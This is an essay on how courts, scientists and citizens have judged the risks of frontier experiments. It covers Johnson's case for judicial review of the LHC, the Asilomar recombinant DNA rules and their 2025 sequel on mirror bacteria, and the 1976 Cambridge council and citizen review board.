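Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, thought it unacceptable that no court could examine such a danger. In *The Black Hole Case*, he imagines a judge who has jurisdiction and must decide whether to halt the LHC until a full trial.

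Under one American test, the judge would compare the hardship to each side and ask whether the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions". The comparison is easy, because no delay to an experiment is as bad as the loss of the Earth. The decision then depends on whether the doubts are serious, which a judge can't work out from the physics. A hearing may come ten days after the defendant receives notice. CERN's John Ellis, the first author of the 2008 safety report, seemed to think that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too hard even for physicists from other fields.

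Expert witnesses would not solve this because, as Johnson puts it, nearly all of them fear either for their livelihoods or for their lives. He finds cost-benefit analysis no better, since small changes to Posner's figures turn a loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. American accident law generally awards damages for the victim's suffering or the family's loss but not for death itself, so an instant and painless end of the world might count as no damage.

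Johnson answers that judges should examine the people and the process instead of the equations. He points to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, which investigators blamed on NASA's culture as much as on the piece of foam that broke its heat shield. He suggests four things to look at.

- **The theory.** New and fast-changing theory deserves less trust. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make black holes. In 2003 they said that any black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 they turned to white dwarfs.
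- **The work.** Any calculation or measurement may contain a mistake. Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for their observations of five of the eight white dwarfs, and the astronomers probably had no idea that anyone would use their data to judge the safety of a machine.
- **Credulity and neglect.** Honest people may talk each other into a shared mistake, or look only for evidence that supports what they already believe.
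- **Bias and influence.** Almost 9,000 physicists took part in CERN's experiments, and a young particle physicist who called the LHC dangerous might have damaged his or her career.

On a first look, Johnson thought the results "unpromising for CERN", but he did not say that the LHC should stop. He wanted a judge to decide after hearing witnesses and seeing internal documents.

His history of the theory is a little unfair. He lists evaporation as an argument that CERN had "abandoned", but physicists kept it and added a second argument in case it failed. The 1999 claim is a better example, because new theories undermined it within two years.

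### Would this let anyone stop research?

Johnson acknowledges the objection that if judges halted every experiment they could not understand, they would become "marionettes" in the hands of anyone with a frivolous complaint. The German judges likewise worried that people could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

Johnson's four tests do not fully answer this objection. Frontier research nearly always involves new theory and difficult calculations, and the people who understand it usually have careers in it. A harmless experiment could therefore do almost as badly on the tests as a dangerous one.

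Johnson's tests help a judge estimate how likely a safety report is to be wrong. The formula for argument failure also requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong. The tests help little with that estimate, which depends on someone considering the physics.

He does find a precedent for stopping an activity because of an improbable harm. In 1946 a federal appeals court considered a Kentucky coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The trial judge had refused to stop the mining because a slide was so unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But in that case everyone knew that mountainsides can slide and that trains ran below. The German judges made a similar distinction between the LHC and nuclear power stations, where nobody disputes that the radioactivity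 exists and can kill.

The German requirement and Johnson's tests would work better together than alone. A judge would look into how the laboratory had checked the danger only after objectors had described a coherent mechanism and answered the main evidence against it. Plaga might have met those conditions, since he set out a calculation and replied to his critics, though he may well have been wrong. The judge could also order something short of a permanent ban. The Hawaii suit, for example, would only have required a pause while American agencies wrote an environmental study if it had succeeded.

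### Who decided, and how independent the reviews were

Because the courts did not stop the colliders, the decision stayed with the laboratories and the governments that paid for them. At Brookhaven, the director chose the reviewers and the US government authorised the experiments. At CERN, a director-general runs the laboratory and answers to a council in which each member state has one vote. A committee of scientists advises the council. Politicians could have stopped either machine, but all the detailed advice they had on whether to do so came from physicists.

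The Brookhaven reviewers at least came from universities and other institutes. CERN's reviewers were much less independent, since four of the five were on its staff, and one of the reviewers, Ellis, did not behave like a neutral assessor. In a talk at CERN in August 2008, he said he wanted to give colleagues "the ammunition" to persuade others that the collider was safe. He called its critics "nuts" and suggested that Wagner was after money, although Wagner had asked only for an injunction. He also said the best way to end the argument was to switch the machine on. Johnson points out that this would prove nothing, because the feared black holes would at first grow slowly and unnoticed.

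The laboratory also had reason to fear bad publicity. Johnson quotes a leading CERN physicist, apparently Mangano, as saying that most member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". If Mangano believed that, he was reviewing the collider's safety while thinking that finding it unsafe might close his laboratory.

None of this shows that the reviewers got the physics wrong. Other physicists supported their conclusion, including the UK Institute of Physics and the particle physics division of the American Physical Society, though many of them also wanted the LHC to run. The German parliament's research service had a physicist on its own staff write a paper on the question, Lübbert (2008), *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*.

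The reviews largely did require specialists, as their defenders usually argue, but the laboratory didn't have to choose or employ those specialists itself. Kent, who had no part in the experiment, found mistakes that the Brookhaven panel had missed, but only after the laboratory had published its conclusions. A laboratory could have paid two or three people like him to do the same work beforehand.

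### Proposals for an outside body

Posner had already suggested an American review board with the power to forbid experiments. In 2009 the legal scholar Euan MacDonald, responding to Johnson's blog posts, proposed dealing with accelerator safety through international administrative law. Johnson imagined a "Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration" whose rules courts could enforce. A judge would then only have to decide whether a laboratory had broken the rules, which is much easier than deciding whether a black hole would destroy the Earth.

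No such body seems to have been created. In 2016 Johnson was still complaining, in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, that American law let government agencies decide for themselves whether their experiments were safe enough.

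## Asilomar: scientists set the rules for recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists had no outside body to judge the safety of recombinant DNA experiments, so they judged it themselves, long before anyone proposed such a body for colliders. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and the following year they wrote the rules for resuming them.

The technique depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 a student in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI. It leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can use it to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and insert a gene from another organism. The researcher then puts the ring into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies the foreign gene along with its own. By 1974 biologists had copied toad genes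 this way.

The choice of bacterium was part of the problem, because *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for resisting an antibiotic or making a toxin might therefore spread from the laboratory strain to others. DNA from a virus that causes tumours might reach people in the same way. Biologists also worried about effects that nobody could foresee, since the organisms were new.

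### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

Scientists first worried about tumour viruses. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look cancerous. It had also contaminated early polio vaccines given to several million people, with no apparent rise in cancer. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how a younger microbiologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to the plan. Pollack later called the situation in the field a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

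In January 1973 about 100 scientists discussed cancer viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people died, this might be "a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. He was weighing deaths against benefits, as Posner later did for RHIC. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, could not accept this so easily because of who would bear the risk. He said that the people who died might have no connection with the work and would certainly have no share in the fame.

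### How large a disaster did anyone fear?

Most of the biologists who raised the alarm did not think humanity itself was in danger. Two eminent scientists had larger fears.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements had helped others work out the structure of DNA, warned in *Science* in 1976 that the experiments were terrifyingly irreversible, according to the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015). He thought scientists had mistreated two nuclei, first the atom's and then the cell's. Khan (2008), in *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods*, quotes him describing genetic engineering as "an irreversible attack on the biosphere".

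Robert Sinsheimer, who headed the biology division at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), feared breaching what he called nature's "evolutionary barrier" between species, according to Time's *Doomsday* (c. 1977). He said in a speech that mankind "had not yet earned the right" to try genetic engineering, *Tinkering with genes* reports (Dixon, 1975). He had been much more hopeful in 1972, when he discussed changing human genes and saw a choice between going ahead "with all the wisdom we can develop" and stagnating in fear.

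A critic in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) explained that the barrier might matter because evolution usually changes genes in tiny steps, while the new methods could move whole blocks of them at once. The worry was reasonable at the time, though biologists later found that distant species exchange genes in nature too.

Neither man seems to have estimated the probability of a disaster or described how one would kill everybody. Their main argument was that nobody can recall an organism once it has spread. This is a good reason for caution, because irreversibility limits how much anyone can learn from a mistake. But an irreversible change may still be harmless, so the argument does not show how bad the outcome would be.

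The National Library of Medicine describes a letter in which Berg criticised Sinsheimer for campaigning against the research while seeking money for a containment laboratory at Caltech. I don't think the two conflict, since someone who considers an experiment dangerous has a reason to want it done in a containment laboratory.

### The moratorium

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried genes for resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the scientists still present took about half an hour to decide to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) asked the Academy to set up a committee to study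 the problem, and *Science* published their letter that September.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, and he met with six colleagues for a day in April 1974. Berg recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their appeal, usually called the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signers included Watson, Boyer and Cohen.

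The signers asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked colleagues only to "carefully" weigh plans to insert other animal DNA. They asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

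Scientists complied, although many disliked the request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". *Time* found a partial precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. But those physicists wanted to keep results secret, not to prevent the experiments.

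### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg chose the guests, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the audience that if it could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The conference did not agree easily. A panel on plasmids proposed a long list of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked which of its members had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had very little. Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped start the moratorium.

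A panel on animal viruses thought most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented, saying researchers should wait until they had DNA carriers that were safe at least in theory. The panel moved towards his position the next day.

Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard at all. He urged the meeting to consider using bacteria and viruses too weak to live outside a laboratory. Some of the scientists stayed up that night to sketch a safer virus for carrying genes.

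On the third evening, lawyers told the participants that the public would want a say and explained how courts might hold researchers liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and on the last morning Berg called for a vote on it as the lunch bell rang. Only four or five people voted against it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support the statement without seeing its wording. Anderson voted in favour but later said he had not had time to consider all the issues.

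### Matching the precautions to the suspected danger

The organisers published the result that June as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). It grades experiments by how dangerous they might be and sets the containment for each grade. Physical containment uses barriers such as filters and air locks. Biological containment uses hosts that cannot survive in the wild, and plasmids or viruses that cannot move to other hosts.

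| Grade | What the researchers expected | Physical containment | Host and carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that they could assess accurately and thought minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary ones |
| Low | A new organism, but apparently no more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones became available |
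| Moderate | Some probability of a significant threat to health or ecology | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Much less able to multiply outside |
| High | Possibly severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, exhaust air burned or filtered | Rigorously tested and confined to the laboratory |

Experiments with bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature needed only minimal precautions. Random pieces of DNA from mammals, and especially from primates, needed moderate physical containment and a weakened host, because they might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals usually needed low-level containment. Researchers could relax the precautions for a piece of mammalian DNA once they had identified what was in it.

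For the time being, the organisers ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, copying DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

No probability appears anywhere in the scheme. Berg and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate the risks accurately because of "our ignorance of the probability" that the dangers would appear. Their rule still makes sense without one. Suppose that *h* is the chance that a new organism would do serious harm if it became established outside, and *e* is the chance that it escapes and survives there. Then

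chance of harm = *h* × *e*.

Nobody knew *h*, but a weakened host that made *e* 10,000 times smaller would also make the chance of harm 10,000 times smaller, whatever *h* was. The organisers thought that weakened hosts could improve safety by "many orders of magnitude". Biologists could therefore know that they had made an experiment much safer without knowing how dangerous it had been.

A probability threshold like Kent's would have required the scientists to have a value or a bound for the whole product before starting. They had neither, and there was no well-counted natural record of similar experiments, as there was with cosmic rays for the colliders. A strictly applied threshold would therefore have forbidden nearly all their experiments.

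The weakness of the Asilomar rule is that it doesn't say how small the remaining danger must be. Two biologists could agree that primate DNA was riskier than frog DNA and still disagree about whether either was safe to use. The grades also rested on guesses about *h*, and Fredrickson says the panel on DNA from higher organisms applied its containment conditions arbitrarily. Its members knew that the experiments they wanted to restrict were the ones that would eventually answer their questions.

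The organisers tried to deal with this by making the rules provisional. They wanted strict protection at first, regular reassessment, and studies of how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab. This approach suits a danger that small accidents or controlled tests are likely to reveal. It suits Chargaff's fear less well, because revising the rules cannot undo the spread of an organism.

### What the conference left out

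The organisers deliberately kept ethics, including the genetic engineering of human beings, off the agenda. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that there was too little time, that such uses were still speculative, and that the safety of laboratory workers and the public seemed more urgent.

Weapons do not appear in the published statement either, although a list of experiments too dangerous to perform might interest anyone who wanted to cause harm. It is unclear whether the organisers decided to leave weapons out or did not pursue the topic.

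Scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended Asilomar, and the organisers warned that large-scale work in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later. But they did not try to settle who should profit or what rules companies should follow.

The choice of guests also affected what the meeting could discuss. Most were molecular biologists. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who says he voted against the final statement, thought there should have been ecologists with a global view. Anderson said afterwards that the participants, few of whom had handled dangerous germs, were "a bunch of innocents abroad". Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, argued in an open letter that scientists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and called for the moratorium to continue until the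 public had more say. The participants received copies of the letter but did not formally discuss it.

### Self-restraint and self-interest

To their credit, the biologists acted quickly, even though it delayed their own research. Less than three years after scientists first joined plasmids with EcoRI, they had paused the experiments that worried them most and agreed on a detailed set of precautions. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, had already stopped experiments of his own in response to the Berg letter. A legislature would probably have taken longer, and would have needed advice from many of the same people.

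Some critics nevertheless saw self-interest in the process. The people who wrote the rules wanted to do the research, and several were competing to do it first. I think this criticism of the moratorium is weak, since ambitious scientists had good reason to say nothing in 1974. It is a stronger criticism of the conference, where nearly everyone with a vote stood to gain from resuming the research. Their interests differed, because strict rules would hurt some specialities more than others, but nobody there represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

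The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson summarises, objected to how the organisers had chosen participants, limited the discussion and handled dissent. He suggested inviting nominations from health organisations and consulting environmental groups and people concerned with workplace safety. He admitted that the organisers might have lost control of the issues in a more open process, though some critics would have considered that an advantage.

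People can disagree about whether avoiding legislation was a success. Lederberg warned at the meeting that the panel's recommendations might become law. Berg and Singer see it as a benefit that Congress passed no restrictive national law, and think open debate helped scientists earn enough trust to keep flexible guidelines. A critic who believed the public should decide, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, would soon try to do, would see this more as scientists keeping the decision for themselves.

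Watson turned against the restrictions before the conference ended. A couple of years later, according to Time, he was calling critics of the research "kooks" and "incompetents". His change of mind carries some weight because he had signed the Berg letter, but it came before most of the reassuring evidence existed.

Berg kept defending the process but accepted that the fears had been mistaken. In 1995 he and Singer wrote that opinion by then overwhelmingly favoured the scientists who had seen no risk at all. They also regretted that, because the debate had focused on how new the technique was, regulators kept applying stricter rules to engineered crops than to conventionally bred ones, whose genetic changes might be less well understood.

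### How the rules relaxed

The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. They were strict at first, banning some experiments and requiring heavy physical and biological containment for others.

Evidence was already appearing that the main fear was exaggerated. At Asilomar, Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In 1977, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the danger that K-12 could become a serious cause of epidemics. In The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, one contributor argued that biologists could have drawn more reassurance from evolution and epidemiology all along.

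The rules did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done "literally millions" of experiments without any documented harm to public health. By then, most of the work was unregulated, and some schools taught it.

This clean record sets only an upper bound on the chance of a noticeable disaster. If the true chance were at that bound, repeating the same number of experiments would cause about three disasters on average. The record also provides little evidence about the experiments that scientists deferred. The better reason for confidence is that biologists learned why K-12 is so harmless and found that genes often move between species without human help.

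Fredrickson argues against judging the conference by the fact that the feared hazards never appeared. I agree, and what biologists learned later doesn't make the moratorium a mistake either. In 1974 they did not know whether their experiments were dangerous, and they lost only some months of work to the pause. The strict rules that followed are harder to defend in detail, especially after 1977.

### The 2025 meeting and mirror life

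Fifty years later, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* calls the original conference a "touchstone" that people invoke for each powerful new technology, including gene editing and AI. The 2025 organisers included biological weapons this time and invited many younger researchers. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication on genetically modified organisms, criticised the meeting as another closed-door event with selected participants.

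The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people could do this kind of work in 1975, so it could be kept more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread. The 2025 meeting also required less agreement. Participants produced "entreaties", or calls for action, each of which needed the support of only 10% of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

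They came close to consensus on one subject, mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the reverse versions of some of these molecules, but nobody has built a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of them. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so the fear is that they would hardly respond to a mirror bacterium. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that dozens of leading researchers have warned of devastating microbes against which we would have no defence.

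Slides published by the National Academies conclude that "mirror bacteria should not be created", and that nobody should fund or conduct research aimed at making them or at key technologies that would make them possible. Drugs might help people, but they would be extremely difficult to distribute worldwide during a pandemic and could not protect wild plants and animals. According to a report on the 2025 meeting, quoted in the slides, nobody there argued that the benefits of mirror life outweighed the risks.

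This goes further than the 1975 rules, which postponed the most dangerous experiments until better containment was available and relied on researchers learning more as they went along. If a mirror bacterium could spread through ecosystems unchecked, a single escape might be enough to cause a disaster, which is close to Chargaff's argument about irreversibility. Nobody knows how likely such a disaster would be, but giving up mirror bacteria seems to be a small loss, whereas giving up recombinant DNA would have been a great loss to biology.

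Banning the technologies that lead to mirror life is harder, because mirror molecules may be useful in medicine and scientists would have to decide where ordinary chemistry ends. *On Trust*, a participant's account from the MIT Media Lab, mentions an agreement to forgo the research as one possible outcome of the meeting, but describes the work as still in progress.

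## Cambridge, 1976: a city decides on recombinant DNA

The scientists at Asilomar wrote rules for their own laboratories without consulting the people who lived nearby. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, decided it should have a say. It considered banning recombinant DNA work, and eight months later it allowed most of the work to continue under stricter rules than the federal government's.

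### Harvard's laboratory and the mayor

Harvard wanted to convert two rooms into a "P3" laboratory. P3 was the second strictest of four levels of physical containment in guidelines the NIH was drafting. The NIH provided $500,000, and the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne led the plan, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a German study of how historians documented the dispute.

The city required a public meeting before construction. Harvard announced the meeting in February 1976 among the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of local regulation around Boston. The notice mentioned tumours, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

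Some Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a university meeting about the plan. According to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode from the Science History Institute, she had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space, the night before. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

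Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. Leber thinks he probably took up the laboratory issue to win votes, but he also had reasons to care about it. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people were used to others deciding what to build next to their homes. Scheffler reports that Vellucci also suspected his father had died of a disease caught at work in the city.

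### The hearings and the moratorium

The council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH published its guidelines. The room was full, and the hearing lasted until about midnight. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearing, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people there were not scientists and did not understand the abbreviations. Protesters held a sign reading "No recombination without representation".

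Vellucci asked whether the scientists could guarantee there was no risk. Ptashne answered that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. A councillor, David Clem, asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne called the probability "extraordinarily low" and said that people took bigger risks every day crossing the street.

Neither man had a good way to talk about the danger. No activity, including crossing the street, could pass Vellucci's test. But Ptashne's comparison was also flawed, because pedestrians choose to cross and their injuries can't spread to other people as an infection can.

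According to Leber, Clem also pointed out that Ptashne wanted to do the experiments because biologists knew so little about the genes of higher organisms, yet he claimed to know enough to rule out danger. This is a fair challenge, though biologists can know that a weakened bacterium will die outside the laboratory without knowing what its new gene does.

Hubbard warned that researchers would carry bacteria out on their clothes, skin and hair. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, testified that people in his laboratory got sick. He worked with ordinary disease germs such as salmonella, so his testimony was good evidence that organisms escape from laboratories, but not that engineered organisms would do any harm after escaping.

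Vellucci then proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne protested that this would stop almost every experiment in his department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. On 7 July, after a second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments needing P3 or P4 containment. It also voted to set up a citizens' board to study the hazards.

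The moratorium probably exempted the supposedly safer experiments, because critics complained about this at the time, although some later histories describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The complaint came from the Boston members of Science for the People, in the group's *Current Opinion* (1976). King belonged to this activist group, which had written to the Asilomar conference asking for public participation. The exempted experiments had almost no physical barriers around them, and they were graded as safer under the guidelines although nobody had measured the risk. If the grades were wrong, the council might have stopped the less dangerous work and allowed the more dangerous. The group also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. It wanted a national moratorium that covered companies and the military too.

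The council evidently renewed its moratorium in the autumn, since it was still in force in January. This would explain why many accounts say it lasted six months.

### How the review board worked

The city manager appointed nine people to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board in August. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) list a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, a university teacher, a homemaker and an engineer. The nurse was also a nun. None of them did biological research or had a stake in recombinant DNA. The first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which is probably why newspapers described eight members in January. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor, took over as chairman.

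The university teacher was Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts, who sympathised with Science for the People and later wrote a well-known history of the controversy. He was not neutral, but the board as a whole was not an activist group.

The members met about twice a week for more than four months, in open and closed sessions, and heard 75 hours of testimony. Witnesses included NIH officials, famous supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The board cross-examined them like a jury allowed to ask its own questions, and every member could help decide which issues were still unresolved. Park and Thacher think the scientists' public disagreement mattered because it let the board set one expert's claims against another's.

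According to Scheffler, the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. This puts the burden of proof on the scientists, but it is much more sensible than demanding zero risk. A criminal court can convict somebody without being certain, because only reasonable doubts count.

The members did have doubts. Krimsky wrote in a comment printed with Park and Thacher's article that many assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Scientists had argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, or extrapolated from a few tests under ideal conditions. Some members suspected that weakened bacteria might do better in a working laboratory than they had in those tests.

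### Why the board let the research continue

The board reported on 5 January 1977. It recommended allowing experiments up to P3, under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules:

- Every P3 experiment had to use an "EK-2" host, a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory.
- Laboratories had to monitor whether engineered organisms escaped or survived, and check the health of their workers.
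- A new city committee would oversee the safety committees that the NIH already required at each university.

The board also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA. The NIH rules dealt mainly with the immediate spread of germs, but the board was also thinking of diseases that might take years to appear, which researchers could detect only if they knew whom to follow.

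The board did not find the research harmless. According to a June 2026 retrospective in Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, the research's supporters made the more polished case and had the existing data on their side. The added safeguards addressed some of the remaining doubts. The board wrote in its report that knowledge could not justify endangering the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". In effect, the board's eight members acted as that informed citizenry and accepted the risks on certain conditions.

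The EK-2 rule was the most important addition. Dalton's Harvard Crimson article, *DNA, Eventually*, quotes Hayes as saying that the rule added "one more caution" without much trouble for the researcher. The board worried that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories. Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, replied that the precautions would be safe enough for P4 work, and that he did not think any other NIH-funded site used them for P3. He otherwise praised the board's report. Wald praised it too, though he still opposed the research.

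Mayor Vellucci asked to extend the moratorium by 90 days and got 30. The extension delayed MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready and had never been his main target. It did not affect Harvard, whose laboratory would not be ready until May or June.

On 7 February the council voted on an ordinance. Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban and lost, then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci also filed an affidavit to record his opposition. Park and Thacher say that a ban on P3 and P4 work failed by 6 votes to 5, but the council had only nine members. The ordinance prohibited P4 experiments and created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee. Unlike the NIH guidelines, it applied to private companies as well as federally funded laboratories.

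### The case for a public decision

People who bear a risk have some claim to be asked about it, and the claim was strong in Cambridge because laboratory staff and their neighbours would probably have been the first to suffer from a leak. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. When Mayor Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if this were happening in his own town, the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

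The review board only partly met that claim. Its eight members could weigh the danger carefully for the city, but they could not consent to it on the residents' behalf. The elected council had a better right to do so, but the people of Boston, just across the river, had no vote in Cambridge.

Another argument is that scientists should not set the rules for their own research. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular. According to Park and Thacher, the panel that turned Asilomar's conclusions into federal guidelines consisted mostly of scientists who used recombinant DNA or planned to. King told the council that this was like letting the tobacco industry write the rules on tobacco safety. Clem asked Maxine Singer, the biochemist who presented the guidelines for the NIH, whether she believed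 in civilian control of the military.

If self-interest had badly distorted the guidelines, an independent board should have found them far too weak. The Cambridge board tightened them but kept their basic structure, which suggests that the scientists had not abused their position very much. This evidence is limited, because the board also learned most of its biology from scientists. Still, its agreement gave worried residents better reason for confidence than another assurance from Harvard would have.

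King also argued that whether to go ahead with the research was a social decision, not a scientific one. Scientists could choose which pipette to use, he said, but the public should make this decision because it paid the taxes and bore the risk.

In the case of the EK-2 rule, for example, Hayes and Meselson do not seem to have disputed that weakened bacteria were safer, but they disagreed about whether a P3 experiment needed that much safety. Biology alone cannot answer that question. Kent made a similar point about the colliders, arguing that physicists could calculate a bound but had no special authority to say what bound was good enough.

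But King's distinction is less clear than it sounds, because how much caution people want depends on how dangerous they think the work is, and they need science to judge that. The rules were later relaxed mostly because of evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was feeble, not because attitudes to risk had changed.

### The case for leaving it to experts

The most obvious objection is that people without scientific training may misjudge the hazard. Vellucci gave them reason to when he said on television that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". His first resolution would have stopped all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years, including the experiments that the guidelines graded as safer.

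The review board did much better, although none of its members did biological research. Some had medical or technical training, and the board had time and heard witnesses from both sides. Its members also didn't have to win an election. The case therefore supports the narrower objection that a crowded hearing is a bad place to decide how dangerous a bacterium is. Many of the molecular biologists were not experts on epidemics either, as Ephraim Anderson had pointed out at Asilomar.

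Clem admitted that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he examined how the scientists had written their guidelines. Eric Johnson later recommended much the same approach to judges in the collider cases, and it has the same weakness here. A conflict of interest is a reason to check the science again, but it doesn't show how likely the bacteria are to cause disease.

Critics also feared that local politics would be arbitrary, and the record supports this fear. The moratorium began as a quarrel with Harvard but delayed MIT. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed its own recombinant DNA rules while passing another ordinance. The mistake came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. By then the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that it could hardly function.

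Vellucci's position changed too. He voted against the revised ordinance of 1981, which set terms for commercial work. The following year, before a hearing on another company, the Genetics Institute, he privately told its chief executive that he wanted the firm in Cambridge but would "roast" him in public for political reasons. Scheffler quotes the executive's recollection of the conversation.

The hardest objection to answer is that one city cannot accept a risk on behalf of the world. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, raised it unintentionally while trying to calm the city's residents. He asked why people were talking only about Cambridge, since an organism that escaped could reach anywhere. If he was right, Harvard had even less authority than the city council to accept the risk.

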